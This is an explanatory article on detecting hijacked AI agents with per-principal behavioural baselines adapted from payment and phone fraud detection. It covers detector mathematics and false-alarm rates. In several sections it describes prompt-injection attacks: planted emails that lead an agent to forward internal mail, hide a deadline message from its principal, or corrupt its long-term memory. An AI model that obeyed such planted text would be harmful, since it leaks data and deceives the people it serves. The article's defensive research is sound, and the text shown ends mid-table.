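# Behavioural baselines for individual principals as a defence against AI agent hijacking

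## Agent hijacking and the proposal to borrow from card fraud

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions, such as sending an email, editing a file, running a command or making a payment. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the agent carries them out as though they came from its principal. One proposed defence, borrowed from payment fraud detection, keeps a statistical record of each principal's normal behaviour, called a baseline, and flags actions by the agent that depart from it.

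### From planted text to action

A chatbot takes in a question and returns an answer, so the direct harm it can do is limited to what it says. An agent has more parts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans and executes sequences of actions towards a goal, and changes its environment through tools or by messaging other agents. A tool is ordinary software that the agent can call, such as a browser, a command line, or the send function of a mail program. Chu observes that each part that makes an agent more useful than a chatbot also gives attackers another way to attack it.

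When a principal asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, the model produces a tool call, a short structured line naming a function and its arguments. The software around the model runs that function and adds the result, the text of the emails, to the model's input. That input now combines the developer's rules, the principal's request and text written by strangers. Developers train models to treat the strangers' words as information and not as orders, but this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it. If one email contains hidden text telling the reader to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address, the model may produce a second tool call that does so, and the software will run it just as it ran the first.

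The forwarding example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September. Anthropic adds that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them. Agents that browse the web give attackers more openings because, as Anthropic notes on its page about injection defences, they can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

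Security writers call the planted instruction a prompt injection, and an indirect one when it arrives in content that the agent reads. NIST, the US standards institute, treats "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection. For counting purposes, it is better to use "prompt injection" for the attempt and "hijack" for an attempt that succeeds, so that the agent takes an action its principal did not ask for. Most attempts fail, and a failed attempt produces no such action for a behavioural defence to detect.

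### How often attacks succeed

The largest public body of evidence comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI laboratories and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, and successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

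To count as a success in this competition, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and usually also had to keep any hint of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. The second condition is irrelevant to a defence that monitors actions, and the success rate is higher without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the condition on the final reply.

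In other respects the setting favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew the exact tool call they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack achieves, not as an estimate of how often attacks occur.

The models in the competition are now at least a generation old, and the better newer ones resist attacks more often. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions because they worked on many models. The figures below show the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

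| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust of the other developers' models, with an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. Most of those models had rates between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was still vulnerable mainly when operating a graphical screen, where its rate at 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

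A low rate applies only to the attacks tested, and benchmarks add new attacks over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on that model's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and that its 15-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0%. The later card reports 4.8% for the same model, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The new attacks probably account for much of the difference.

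Comparing companies is even harder. VentureBeat compared the spring 2026 safety documents of four laboratories and found that the laboratories differed in what they test and publish. Anthropic used an outside benchmark alongside its own browser tests, OpenAI used an internal evaluation of its connectors, and Meta issued no comparable card for a closed model.

Hijacking attempts now rarely succeed against the best models but still often succeed against many others. Because one attacker can send the same injection to many agents, even a low success rate leaves hijackings for a further line of defence to catch.

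### The case for watching behaviour

Most existing defences inspect the text of an incoming email or page for instructions aimed at the agent. But an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly and make it look like the ordinary business correspondence around it. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers adapted to defences with a reported attack success rate of zero and easily broke through them.

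The proponents suggest monitoring the agent's actions instead. However the injection is worded, the attacker gains little until the agent acts, and those actions are recorded in its trace, the sequence of its tool calls with their arguments and results. Card issuers have long used a similar approach. A thief with a valid card number and security code passes every credential check, but the issuer may still stop the payment because the purchase looks unlike the cardholder's usual spending. Similarly, a hijacked agent is properly logged in and has permission to send mail because its job requires it, so access controls don't stop it from sending mail for the attacker.

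Yu and Guo (2026) argue in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* that attacks often unfold over several steps that each look harmless, and that payment-fraud systems succeed by adding up evidence over a sequence instead of judging one event. Their detector computes a risk score before each sensitive tool call from 42 features of the session so far. These include how many of the last three turns used a high-risk tool, how many turns passed between reading a sensitive file and messaging an outside address, and whether the recipient is new, a feature they compare to the "new device" flag in account-fraud systems.

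Yu and Guo generated 12,000 simulated interactions, trained and tuned the detector on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining 2,400. The detector stopped 92% of attack sessions before the harmful step, compared with 15% for a classifier that read only the current message and any outside content attached to it. It also ran in under 5 milliseconds, about nine times faster than the classifiers built on a language model. The speed result is useful, but the detection comparison is weaker than it looks because Yu and Guo designed the attacks so that the signal lay across turns and not in any single message. They acknowledge that the text classifier did poorly because of this design. The experiment shows that a sequence detector can find attacks built as sequences, but it doesn't establish whether real injections look like that.

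The premise that a hijack must show itself in an action is also only partly right. Many hijacks involve an action, and some of those actions are unusual. But in one of the competition's scenarios, an injected email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Mail agents routinely mark messages as read, and leaving something out produces no tool call. Chu describes a slower attack in which a planted document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, with nothing anomalous to detect at either moment.

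Monitoring an agent's actions does not require a baseline. Anthropic's coding product, for instance, pairs a check on incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, whoever the principal is. Another method, a request check, compares the action with what the principal asked for in the current task. A baseline adds the principal's own history. This gives it an advantage the other methods lack, because an attacker who sends the same injection to a thousand inboxes cannot easily make the resulting action look normal for a thousand different people.

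### Denning's model, and two ways to misuse an account

The idea is much older than language models. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which rests on the hypothesis that anyone exploiting a computer system's weaknesses will use the system abnormally. Denning's design collects audit records of who did what to which file or program. It uses them to build a profile of each user, including how often the person logs in, from where, and how much processor time a session takes. It then compares new activity with the profile and reports any departures. Modern baselines use different statistics but follow the same basic method.

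Two of Denning's examples correspond to attacks that people tend to conflate when discussing agents. One is the masquerader, who logs in with somebody else's password and gives himself away by the time, place or pattern of use. This is now called account takeover. A stranger uses the principal's account or agent directly. The other is the Trojan horse, a malicious program hidden inside software that a legitimate user runs, which may be detectable from unusual processor or input and output activity. A hijack resembles the Trojan horse because the right person is logged in on the usual device and has asked for something reasonable, and only the agent's conduct has changed.

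A takeover is easier to detect with a baseline than a hijacking. Everything in the session after a takeover comes from the stranger, so there are many chances to detect a mismatch, whereas nearly everything in a hijacked session is genuine and the foreign part may be a single tool call. Using a stolen card number is a form of takeover, so the best-known successes of card fraud detection come from the easier problem.

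Yu and Guo's framework also covers the case where the user deliberately manipulates the agent. The principal is then the attacker, and a record of the principal's habits protects someone else, such as the company that runs the agent.

### Whose normal behaviour?

"Baseline" can refer to at least three records, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

A baseline per principal describes what one person or organisation normally does through the agent: whom they write to, whom they pay and how much, which files they open and at what hours. A baseline per agent describes how a given agent behaves across all the principals it serves, for example that it usually reads a calendar before it sends an invitation. It has plenty of data from the start, but an attacker can sign up for the same agent and study what is normal for it. A baseline per organisation pools the people and agents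 of one company, and a security team would use it to notice, say, the first message anyone there has sent to a particular domain. (Where the principal is itself a company, it may coincide with the baseline per principal.)

Suppose an agent emails a spreadsheet of salaries to an outside accountant. This is routine by the agent's baseline, since thousands of customers send spreadsheets to accountants. It is also routine by the organisation's baseline if the payroll office uses that accountant every month. But if the principal is an engineer who has never opened a salary file, the action stands out only against that engineer's baseline.

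Yu and Guo's test for a new recipient uses one reference profile fitted to all the benign training sessions, so an address that any simulated user had written to counts as familiar for everyone. This is closest to a baseline per agent. Their results therefore support behavioural monitoring in general, but provide little evidence about whether individual histories would improve it.

### Counting errors

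Any such detector makes two kinds of mistake, and four measures describe them. The counts below are invented and assume 100,000 agent actions, 100 of them caused by a hijacker.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All actions | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Many papers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the detector flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are attacks, here 0.1%. One can also count sessions instead of actions, provided all four measures use the same unit.

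If 0.1% of actions are hijacked, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions will produce about eleven false alarms for every real one. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, and the base rate for hijacks may be far lower than 0.1%. If one session in a thousand contained an injection and one injection in a hundred worked, a hijack would occur in one session in 100,000. Nobody has published a reliable figure for ordinary use, and the competition's success rates can't be used to estimate one because they don't measure how often agents encounter injections.

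Published precision figures depend on how common attacks were in the test set. Yu and Guo report 90% precision at a 66% detection rate, on a test set in which half of the interactions were attacks. If the individual test points were also split about evenly between attack and non-attack, the false-positive rate was around 7%. With the same detection and false-positive rates but only one attack in a thousand, precision would fall below 1%.

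## How a baseline is built and an action is scored

To decide whether to flag an action, a detector records what the agent did, reduces each record to a few features, compares them with the principal's history, and expresses the difference as an anomaly score. Phone companies and banks worked out most of these steps long ago, and researchers now building detectors for agents use much of the same mathematics.

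### Recording actions and choosing features

Phone companies and banks build baselines from records they already keep for billing. A call record gives the start time, duration, origin and destination. A payment record gives the amount, the beneficiary and the country the customer connected from. An agent's trace is the equivalent, but it can hold far more than a phone bill, including the full text of an email.

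Raw values make poor features because they hardly ever repeat. In *BankSealer*, Carminati, Caron and colleagues therefore sorted values into bins. Their system ranks suspicious online payments for a bank's analysts, and a leading Italian bank deployed a version of it. They first gave each bin the same number of payments, but a few very large payments made the top bin cover a huge range, so they split that bin again by the same method. They also replaced clock times with five parts of the day. A payment of €43.17 at 15:02 then becomes a small afternoon payment, which a customer may make regularly.

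The same exercise gave them a reason to keep a record for each customer. Across the whole bank, some attributes had a fairly even spread of values, but within one customer's payments the same attributes clustered on a few. (Whether individual records also catch more fraud than one model for everybody is a separate question.)

For an agent that sends email, the comparable features might be whether the recipient is new, what kind of file is attached, the hour, and what the agent read just before sending. The choice of features matters because no formula can detect a difference they don't record. If the recipient feature records only whether an address is inside or outside the company, an attacker's address looks the same as any client's.

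*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) summarises the last 20 tool calls at each point in a session. The summary holds the share of calls that went to each tool, the entropy of each tool's arguments (a measure of how varied they are), and four statistics on the time between calls. With 28 tools, the largest catalogue in the benchmark, that makes 60 numbers. The summary leaves out who received a message, so messages to a colleague and to an attacker can produce nearly the same numbers. A single injected call also changes the tool shares by only one-twentieth.

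The benchmark *AgentDrift* (2026) includes an even simpler set of features, deliberately crude, for comparison. These features reduce a whole session to six numbers, including the counts of steps and outside recipients. Unlike Yu and Guo's detector, they ignore the order of events.

### A system that learned what to watch

In all these cases people chose the features by hand. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes a program that found features in records of past mobile phone cloning. American phones of the time broadcast two identification numbers unencrypted, and a thief with fairly cheap equipment could capture them and program them into another phone. The thief's calls then appeared on the victim's bill among the victim's own. Because of this mixing, cloning resembles agent hijacking more closely than a takeover in which the stranger does everything, although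 the cloned calls still came from a different person with a different phone.

Fawcett and Provost first tried to classify individual calls as fraudulent or legitimate, and failed for two reasons. First, whether a call is suspicious depends on the account. Suppose half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use the New York accounts in Los Angeles and the Los Angeles accounts in New York. When all the calls are pooled, the place of origin doesn't help identify fraud, even though a Los Angeles call on a New York account is highly suspicious. Second, legitimate customers sometimes make odd calls, so any classifier that caught a useful share of the fraud also produced far too many false alarms. Fawcett and Provost therefore looked for rules one account at a time, and judged a whole day of an account's calls together.

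The first stage mined rules from 879 accounts with more than 500,000 calls. The company had labels for these calls because it credits customers who dispute charges they don't recognise. Within each account, the program searched for conditions that separated the thief's calls from the customer's. One rule covered night calls from the Bronx, and 89% of the matching calls in the account that produced it were fraudulent. Many rules described only one episode, such as short Saturday calls from Freehold. The program found 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts, and from these it selected 99 that together covered the accounts.

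The mining also turned up some false clues. A cell-site number of zero looked like a very strong sign of fraud, but the database's providers explained that the crediting process sometimes overwrote that field. Fawcett and Provost found five or six such values and removed the affected records. A detector trained on simulated hijacks could similarly learn artefacts of the simulation.

The second stage turned each rule into two monitors, 198 in all, which measured how far each customer normally matched the rule. Both kinds of monitor first observed 30 days of fraud-free use. A threshold monitor stored the largest number of matching calls in any one day, and later gave an output of 1 on any day that exceeded it and 0 otherwise. A standard-deviation monitor stored the average daily airtime of matching calls and the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily figure varies. Its output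 for a later day was

(airtime that day − average airtime) ÷ standard deviation

or zero if the airtime was at or below average. If a customer averaged five minutes a night from the Bronx with a standard deviation of two, then a night with 15 minutes gave (15 − 5) ÷ 2 = 5, and a night with three minutes gave zero. Somebody who lived in the Bronx would have a much higher average, so the same 15 minutes might produce no signal at all.

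In the third stage, a selection procedure cut the 198 monitors to 11, and the program learned a weight for each. The detector multiplied each monitor's output by its weight, added the results, and raised an alarm if the sum passed a threshold. Neural networks with extra layers did no better. Fawcett and Provost then adjusted the threshold to minimise cost instead of errors, counting $5 for an analyst's time on each false alarm and 40 cents for each minute of fraud missed.

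Each detector ran ten times on 5,000 account-days, a fifth of which contained fraud. The table gives average results, with cost measured at the threshold that minimised it on the training data.

| Detector | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossible travel | 82% | $17,578 |
| Rules mined from pooled calls (cheaper of two) | 88% | $8,611 |
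| Best single monitor (evening calls) | 89% | $7,940 |
| Unusually high usage for the account | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| Learned system with 11 monitors | 92% | $5,403 |
| Learned system plus hand-built methods | 92% | $5,078 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 80% of the time. The learned system reduced losses by about 70%. An alarm that compared only total usage with the customer's own average achieved almost nine-tenths of that saving, so the simplest individual baseline provided most of the benefit and the mined rules added a smaller improvement. Fawcett and Provost thought the cost calculated for the usage alarm was probably too low, since its false alarms would fall on the best customers.

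The pooled rules also went into monitors that measured each customer's normal level, so their result does not test individual baselines against a common model. The rules were mined without context, and this difference alone raised the cost from $5,403 to $8,611.

In an earlier version of the work, *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective User Profiling*, Fawcett and Provost (1996) reported 94% accuracy for the hand-built methods and 91% for the learned system. They later found that some of the hand-built methods came from a study whose accounts overlapped with the test data, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the overlap.

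The first stage would probably be the hardest to reproduce for agents. Competitions and benchmarks supply plenty of labelled attacks, but they don't include months of one principal's ordinary activity around those attacks.

### Signatures and the speed of forgetting

The cloning detector needed 30 clean days before it could start, judged an account only at the end of a day, and relied on stored averages that went stale as customers' behaviour changed. *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, by Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, describes a baseline that changes with every call, called a signature. A signature estimates how probable each kind of call is for the account, and is stored as a set of histograms of features such as duration, time of day and destination.

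A complete signature would need a separate histogram for every combination of circumstances. Cahill and colleagues count 31 distributions for ten ranges of duration, two periods of the day and two call directions, but only 13 if the direction depends on the time of day and not on the duration. They keep a dependence only if it matters for most accounts and matters a lot for some. In one application, the resulting signatures for about 1.5 million wireless customers took up 300 megabytes, compared with 33 gigabytes for the underlying call records.

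After each call, the system updates a histogram with an exponentially weighted average:

A′ = (1 − w)A + wX

Here A is the old histogram, a list with one probability per bin. X is a list of the same length, with a 1 in the bin where the latest call fell and 0 everywhere else. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest call counts, and A′ is the updated histogram. Suppose an agent's baseline gives one recipient a 10% share of emails and w is 0.05. Another email to that person raises their share to 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%, and everyone else's share shrinks by a twentieth.

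Each new event reduces the weight of every earlier one by the fraction w. With w = 0.05, a call made ten calls ago counts about 60% as much as the latest one, and with w = 0.02 it counts about 82% as much. No single value suits every habit. If an agent sends 80 emails a month, one of them to the principal's accountant, then by the time the next one is due, the previous one keeps less than 2% of its original weight with w = 0.05, so a regular contact has almost disappeared from the baseline. With w = 0.02 it keeps about 20%. But if the principal changes jobs and starts writing to different people, the old habits lose half their weight within 14 emails with w = 0.05, and within 35 with w = 0.02.

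Days of the week need a different update rule. All of Tuesday's calls arrive before any of Wednesday's, so the simple formula would make Tuesday look more and more normal as the day went on.

In *Detecting Cellular Fraud Using Adaptive Prototypes*, Burge and Shawe-Taylor used two update speeds. At each call, a short-term profile kept 90% of its old value and a long-term profile kept 98%, and the system raised an alarm when the two differed too much. An early trial with untuned settings caught 75% of fraudsters and wrongly flagged 4% of valid customers. One alarm came from a sudden drop in activity, which could mean the handset had been stolen. Fawcett and Provost's monitors would have ignored that drop. Burge and Shawe-Taylor doubted that comparing the two profiles was much use for people who seldom make calls.

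Payment networks have also had to decide how recent a baseline needs to be. *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Visa that keeps a twelve-month spending summary for each card, along with records for groups of merchants, merchant categories and locations. A batch job can rebuild all of these every week, whereas Visa's main detection models take months to revise. Adding the records to four of those models improved the company's main performance measure by 9% to 14% in live use. When Fang and colleagues replaced some of the group records with the previous week's, the gains shrank by 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points, so most of the benefit remained.

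A baseline that learns from every event will also learn from fraud. Cahill and colleagues' system therefore uses a call's score to determine whether to update the signature. It always updates after a call that looks legitimate and never after one that looks very suspicious. In between, it updates at random, with a probability that falls as the suspicion rises. This slows baseline poisoning, in which an attacker feeds in bad behaviour until it counts as normal. But a large, genuine change of habits may keep setting off alarms until somebody confirms it is genuine.

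### Scoring a single action by its surprise

The simplest way to score one action is to ask how improbable it is for this principal. The surprise of an observation is

surprise = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the baseline gives to what happened, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2. The unit is the bit. An event that happens half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Something that happens once in 20 times scores 4.3 bits, and something that happens once in 1,000 times scores about 10.

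Surprise is convenient because you can add it up across independent features. Two features are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't help you predict the other. The probability of seeing both values is then the product of their probabilities, so the total surprise is the sum. Carminati and colleagues score payments in essentially this way. They rescale each feature's histogram and add up log(1/frequency) over the features, giving half weight to the internet address and the beneficiary account because these vary so much. They then multiply the total by the amount of the payment to rank the cases for analysts.

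They could not show that their features were independent. Measured correlations were close to zero, but the standard tests broke down because more than half the cells in the table of feature combinations were empty. They assumed independence anyway, partly because it keeps the score readable. An analyst can see, for example, that a payment ranked high mainly because of its destination country.

A value the customer has never produced before has a frequency of zero, which would make its surprise infinite. Carminati and colleagues replace the zero with 0.01 / (1 − f), where f is the fraction of similar customers' payments that have the value. The replacement is 0.01 if none of those payments have it, which gives a surprise of 6.6 bits before any rescaling, and 0.1, or 3.3 bits, if 90% of them do.

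Plain surprise gives rare actions high scores, even though they are often harmless. If an agent has attached a calendar invitation to one email in 240, another such email scores 7.9 bits, although few attackers would have any reason to send one. Cahill and colleagues instead score a call as log(F/A), where A is its probability under the customer's signature and F is its probability under a signature built from known fraud. The score is high only when the call is both unlikely for the customer and relatively likely for a thief. If hijackers attach calendar invitations exactly as rarely as the principal does, the invitation scores zero. This method requires knowing what fraud looks like. Without that knowledge, one can treat all values as equally likely under fraud, but then the calls rank in the same order as they would by surprise alone.

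### Scoring a pattern by its distance

Surprise suits categories, such as recipients and file types. For several numerical features at once, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of numbers lies from its usual average while allowing for how the numbers normally vary together. Shavit uses it in this form:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)]

D is the anomaly score, x is the list of features of the current stretch of activity, and μ is the list of their averages in the baseline. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a small positive constant. The superscript −1 means the inverse of a matrix, and multiplying by the inverse is the matrix equivalent of division. The superscript T turns a column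 of numbers into a row so that the multiplication produces a single number. With one feature and λ set to zero, D is the number of standard deviations between the current value and the baseline average.

The covariance matrix allows D to reflect combinations of values that are more unusual than each value alone. For example, a principal's agent might usually write to more people in sessions where it sends more emails, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two counts. If both counts are two standard deviations above average in a session, D is 2.1. If the number of emails is two standard deviations above average but the number of recipients is two below, D is 6.3, even though each count is as unusual as before. This could happen if an agent were sending files one after another to a single address.

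The constant λ keeps small samples from producing inflated scores. A baseline with 60 features has 1,830 variances and covariances to estimate, and if the history is short, some combinations of features will appear never to vary. Dividing by a variance near zero then turns a trivial difference into an enormous score. Adding λ keeps the divisor from getting that small. With λ = 0.1, the second session's score drops from 6.3 to 5.2, while the first session's score barely changes.

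Shavit compared calculating the averages and covariances from the principal's earlier sessions with calculating them from the current session. The second method needs no stored history but produces no score until the 20th call. Tasks in the benchmark were only three to five calls long, so Shavit had to string 20 to 30 of them together to make sessions that either method could use. A within-session baseline would have very little data for agents with short jobs.

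### The cold start and borrowing from peers

A new principal has no history, and many established ones have very little. In the bank data that Carminati and colleagues used, 92,653 customers made 718,927 transfers in nine months, an average of fewer than eight each. This shortage is usually called the cold-start problem, and the usual remedy is to use other people's history.

Carminati and colleagues describe each customer by six numbers, including the average payment, the average time between payments and the number of payments to foreign accounts. They group customers by the Mahalanobis distance between these descriptions. Most customers fell into one dense cluster, with a few small groups around it. If a customer has too few payments (the cut-off is three), the system scores a new payment using the histograms of the most similar customers as well as the customer's own. If a customer has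 no payments, it treats all customers as similar.

They tested this by adding N artificial frauds to real data and counting how many ranked in the top N. When a thief used stolen credentials to make a transfer from a foreign connection to a foreign account, which would be unusual for almost anyone, 96% of the frauds ranked in the top N for established customers and 93% for new ones. When both the connection and the account were domestic, the figures were 84% and 42%. For top-ups of prepaid cards from a foreign connection, they were 67% and zero. Borrowed history therefore helps mainly with actions that are unusual for everyone, whereas an individual baseline is meant to catch actions that are unusual only for one customer.

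Cahill and colleagues use a new account's first call or first few calls to choose a starting histogram for each part of the signature separately. An account can therefore begin with one group's calling hours and another group's destinations. Each later call moves the signature closer to the customer's own habits. Because the starting histograms come from legitimate accounts, the method can also detect an account that is fraudulent from its first call.

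Comparing an account with its peers is useful even when the account has its own history. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) describes a method by Bolton and Hand that compares an account's average weekly spending with that of similar accounts, which it chooses using a thirteen-week window. The survey gives the score as a standardised distance from the centre of the group. If everyone spends more in December, an account that does the same stays close to its peers, but a baseline built only from its own autumn spending would flag it.

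The other party to an action may also be new. If a purchase is from a cruise line that has never appeared in Visa's records, Fang and colleagues' system uses the record for its merchant category, airline and cruise purchases, and combines it with the card's own summary. Two of their cases show why it helps to have both. The charges came from the same group of merchants, whose record made both look risky. The system caught a fraud that the older model had missed, a charge of $100 to $200 on a card whose own history was neutral. It also withdrew a false alarm about a charge of under $10 on a card whose history looked very safe.

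An email agent could borrow in both ways. A new employee's agent might start from their department's habits, and an address new to one principal may be familiar to colleagues. The principal's mailbox may also ease the cold start, because it often holds years of correspondence from before the agent arrived. That history covers recipients and attachments but not the order in which an agent uses its tools.

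### A tax file sent to a new address

An invented example shows what a score can and cannot distinguish. Over 90 days, a principal's agent sends 240 emails. Twelve go to first-time recipients, and two have a tax file attached. The baseline therefore gives these probabilities:

| Feature of the email | Share of past emails | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| First-time recipient | 12/240 = 5% | 4.3 bits |
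| Tax file attached | 2/240 = 0.83% | 6.9 bits |
| Both, if independent | 1/2,400 = 0.042% | 11.2 bits |

On day 91 the agent sends a tax file to an address it has never used. If the two features are independent, the score is 4.3 + 6.9 = 11.2 bits. At this principal's rate of emailing, such a message would occur on average about once every two and a half years.

That figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. People often send tax files because they have a new accountant or mortgage lender. If one of the two earlier tax files had gone to a first-time recipient, the best estimate of the chance that a tax file goes to someone new would be one half, which is 1 bit instead of 4.3. The total would then be 7.9 bits, or one email in 240. But an estimate based on two emails isn't much better founded than the assumption it replaces.

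The agent might send this email because the principal has hired a new accountant and asked it to send last year's return. It might also send the same return to an attacker after reading a message that contains a planted instruction. In both cases the recipient is new and the attachment is a tax file, so the email scores 11.2 bits. Any other score calculated from these two features, including a Mahalanobis distance or a comparison with known fraud, would also be the same in both cases.

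More features would help only if the two emails differed in them. The hour may well be the same, and the account and software certainly are. An organisation-wide record might show that colleagues already use the accountant, but it would not help if nobody there had used the accountant before. The clearest difference is that the principal asked for only one of the emails. That fact comes from the current task, which a request check would examine, rather than from the last 90 days of activity.

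If the email goes out and the baseline learns from it, the address is no longer new. A second tax file sent to that address would score about 6.4 bits, whether the address belongs to the accountant or the attacker.

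## Setting the alarm threshold and responding to alarms

Before an anomaly score can have any effect, somebody must set the threshold at which it raises an alarm and decide what happens then. The email with the tax file, which scored 11.2 bits, would raise an alarm at a threshold of 10 bits, but at 12 bits the agent would send it without review. A lower threshold catches more hijacks but also flags more legitimate actions. Whether a threshold is useful depends on its detection rate and false-positive rate, how rare hijacks are, and how much disruption a false alarm causes.

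### Why most alarms are false

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, follows from the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Out of N actions, bN are hijacks, and the detector flags dbN of them. The other (1 − b)N actions are legitimate, and the detector flags f(1 − b)N of those. Divide the true alarms by all the alarms, and N cancels out:

precision = db ÷ [db + f(1 − b)]

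Suppose hijackers cause 100 out of 1,000,000 actions, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its precision is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%, so about one alarm in 112 is a real hijack.

Improving the detection rate hardly raises precision, which would still be only 1% if the detector caught all 100 hijacks. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8%. For half the alarms to be real, the 999,900 legitimate actions could produce only 90 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

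Before any alarm, the odds that an action is a hijack are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by d ÷ f, here 90, to about 1 to 111. A second, independent alarm in the same session would multiply them by 90 again, raising precision to 45%. But alarms about one principal are seldom independent, because a new job or client can set off several in a row, and a hijacker may need only one action. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly for security teams when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

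Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made the base-rate argument well known in computer security. The fallacy is to judge what an alarm means without considering how rare attacks are. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day. If one harmless event in 100,000 caused an alarm, about two-thirds of the alarms from a detector that caught every intrusion would be real, compared with 58% for a detector that caught 70% of intrusions. If one harmless event in 1,000 caused an alarm, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

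Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate false alarms up to about half of the total, and thought even that was generous. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already have stopped trusting the system at that point. Every anomaly detector in his comparison had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high to meet that limit. He conceded that his scenario may be too harsh for detectors that look for a stranger using somebody's account, since a stranger would probably leave traces in many more records. A hijack may add only one tool call, which leaves fewer traces to detect.

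### Detectors of hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

Researchers usually test hijack detectors on data in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven varied that share. Six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector.

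Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests, mainly on *AgentDrift*, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces. In 5,536 of them, the agent obeys an injection. The rest include 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 "hard negatives", legitimate sessions whose content resembles an attack. Most of the detectors learned from labelled traces, and each scored a whole session after it had finished. None kept a baseline for an individual principal, so the results are more relevant to thresholds and false alarms than to the value of personal history.

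The usual summary of such a detector's performance is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one attack with one legitimate session, it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, and a security team can't use it alone to estimate how many of its alarms will be false.

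The table shows what Abbasi and colleagues found when they assumed that 2% of sessions contained a successful hijack. They set the thresholds on the training data, except for AlignmentCheck, which used the decision rule released with it.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behavioural features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
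| Behavioural features and tool sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text of the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

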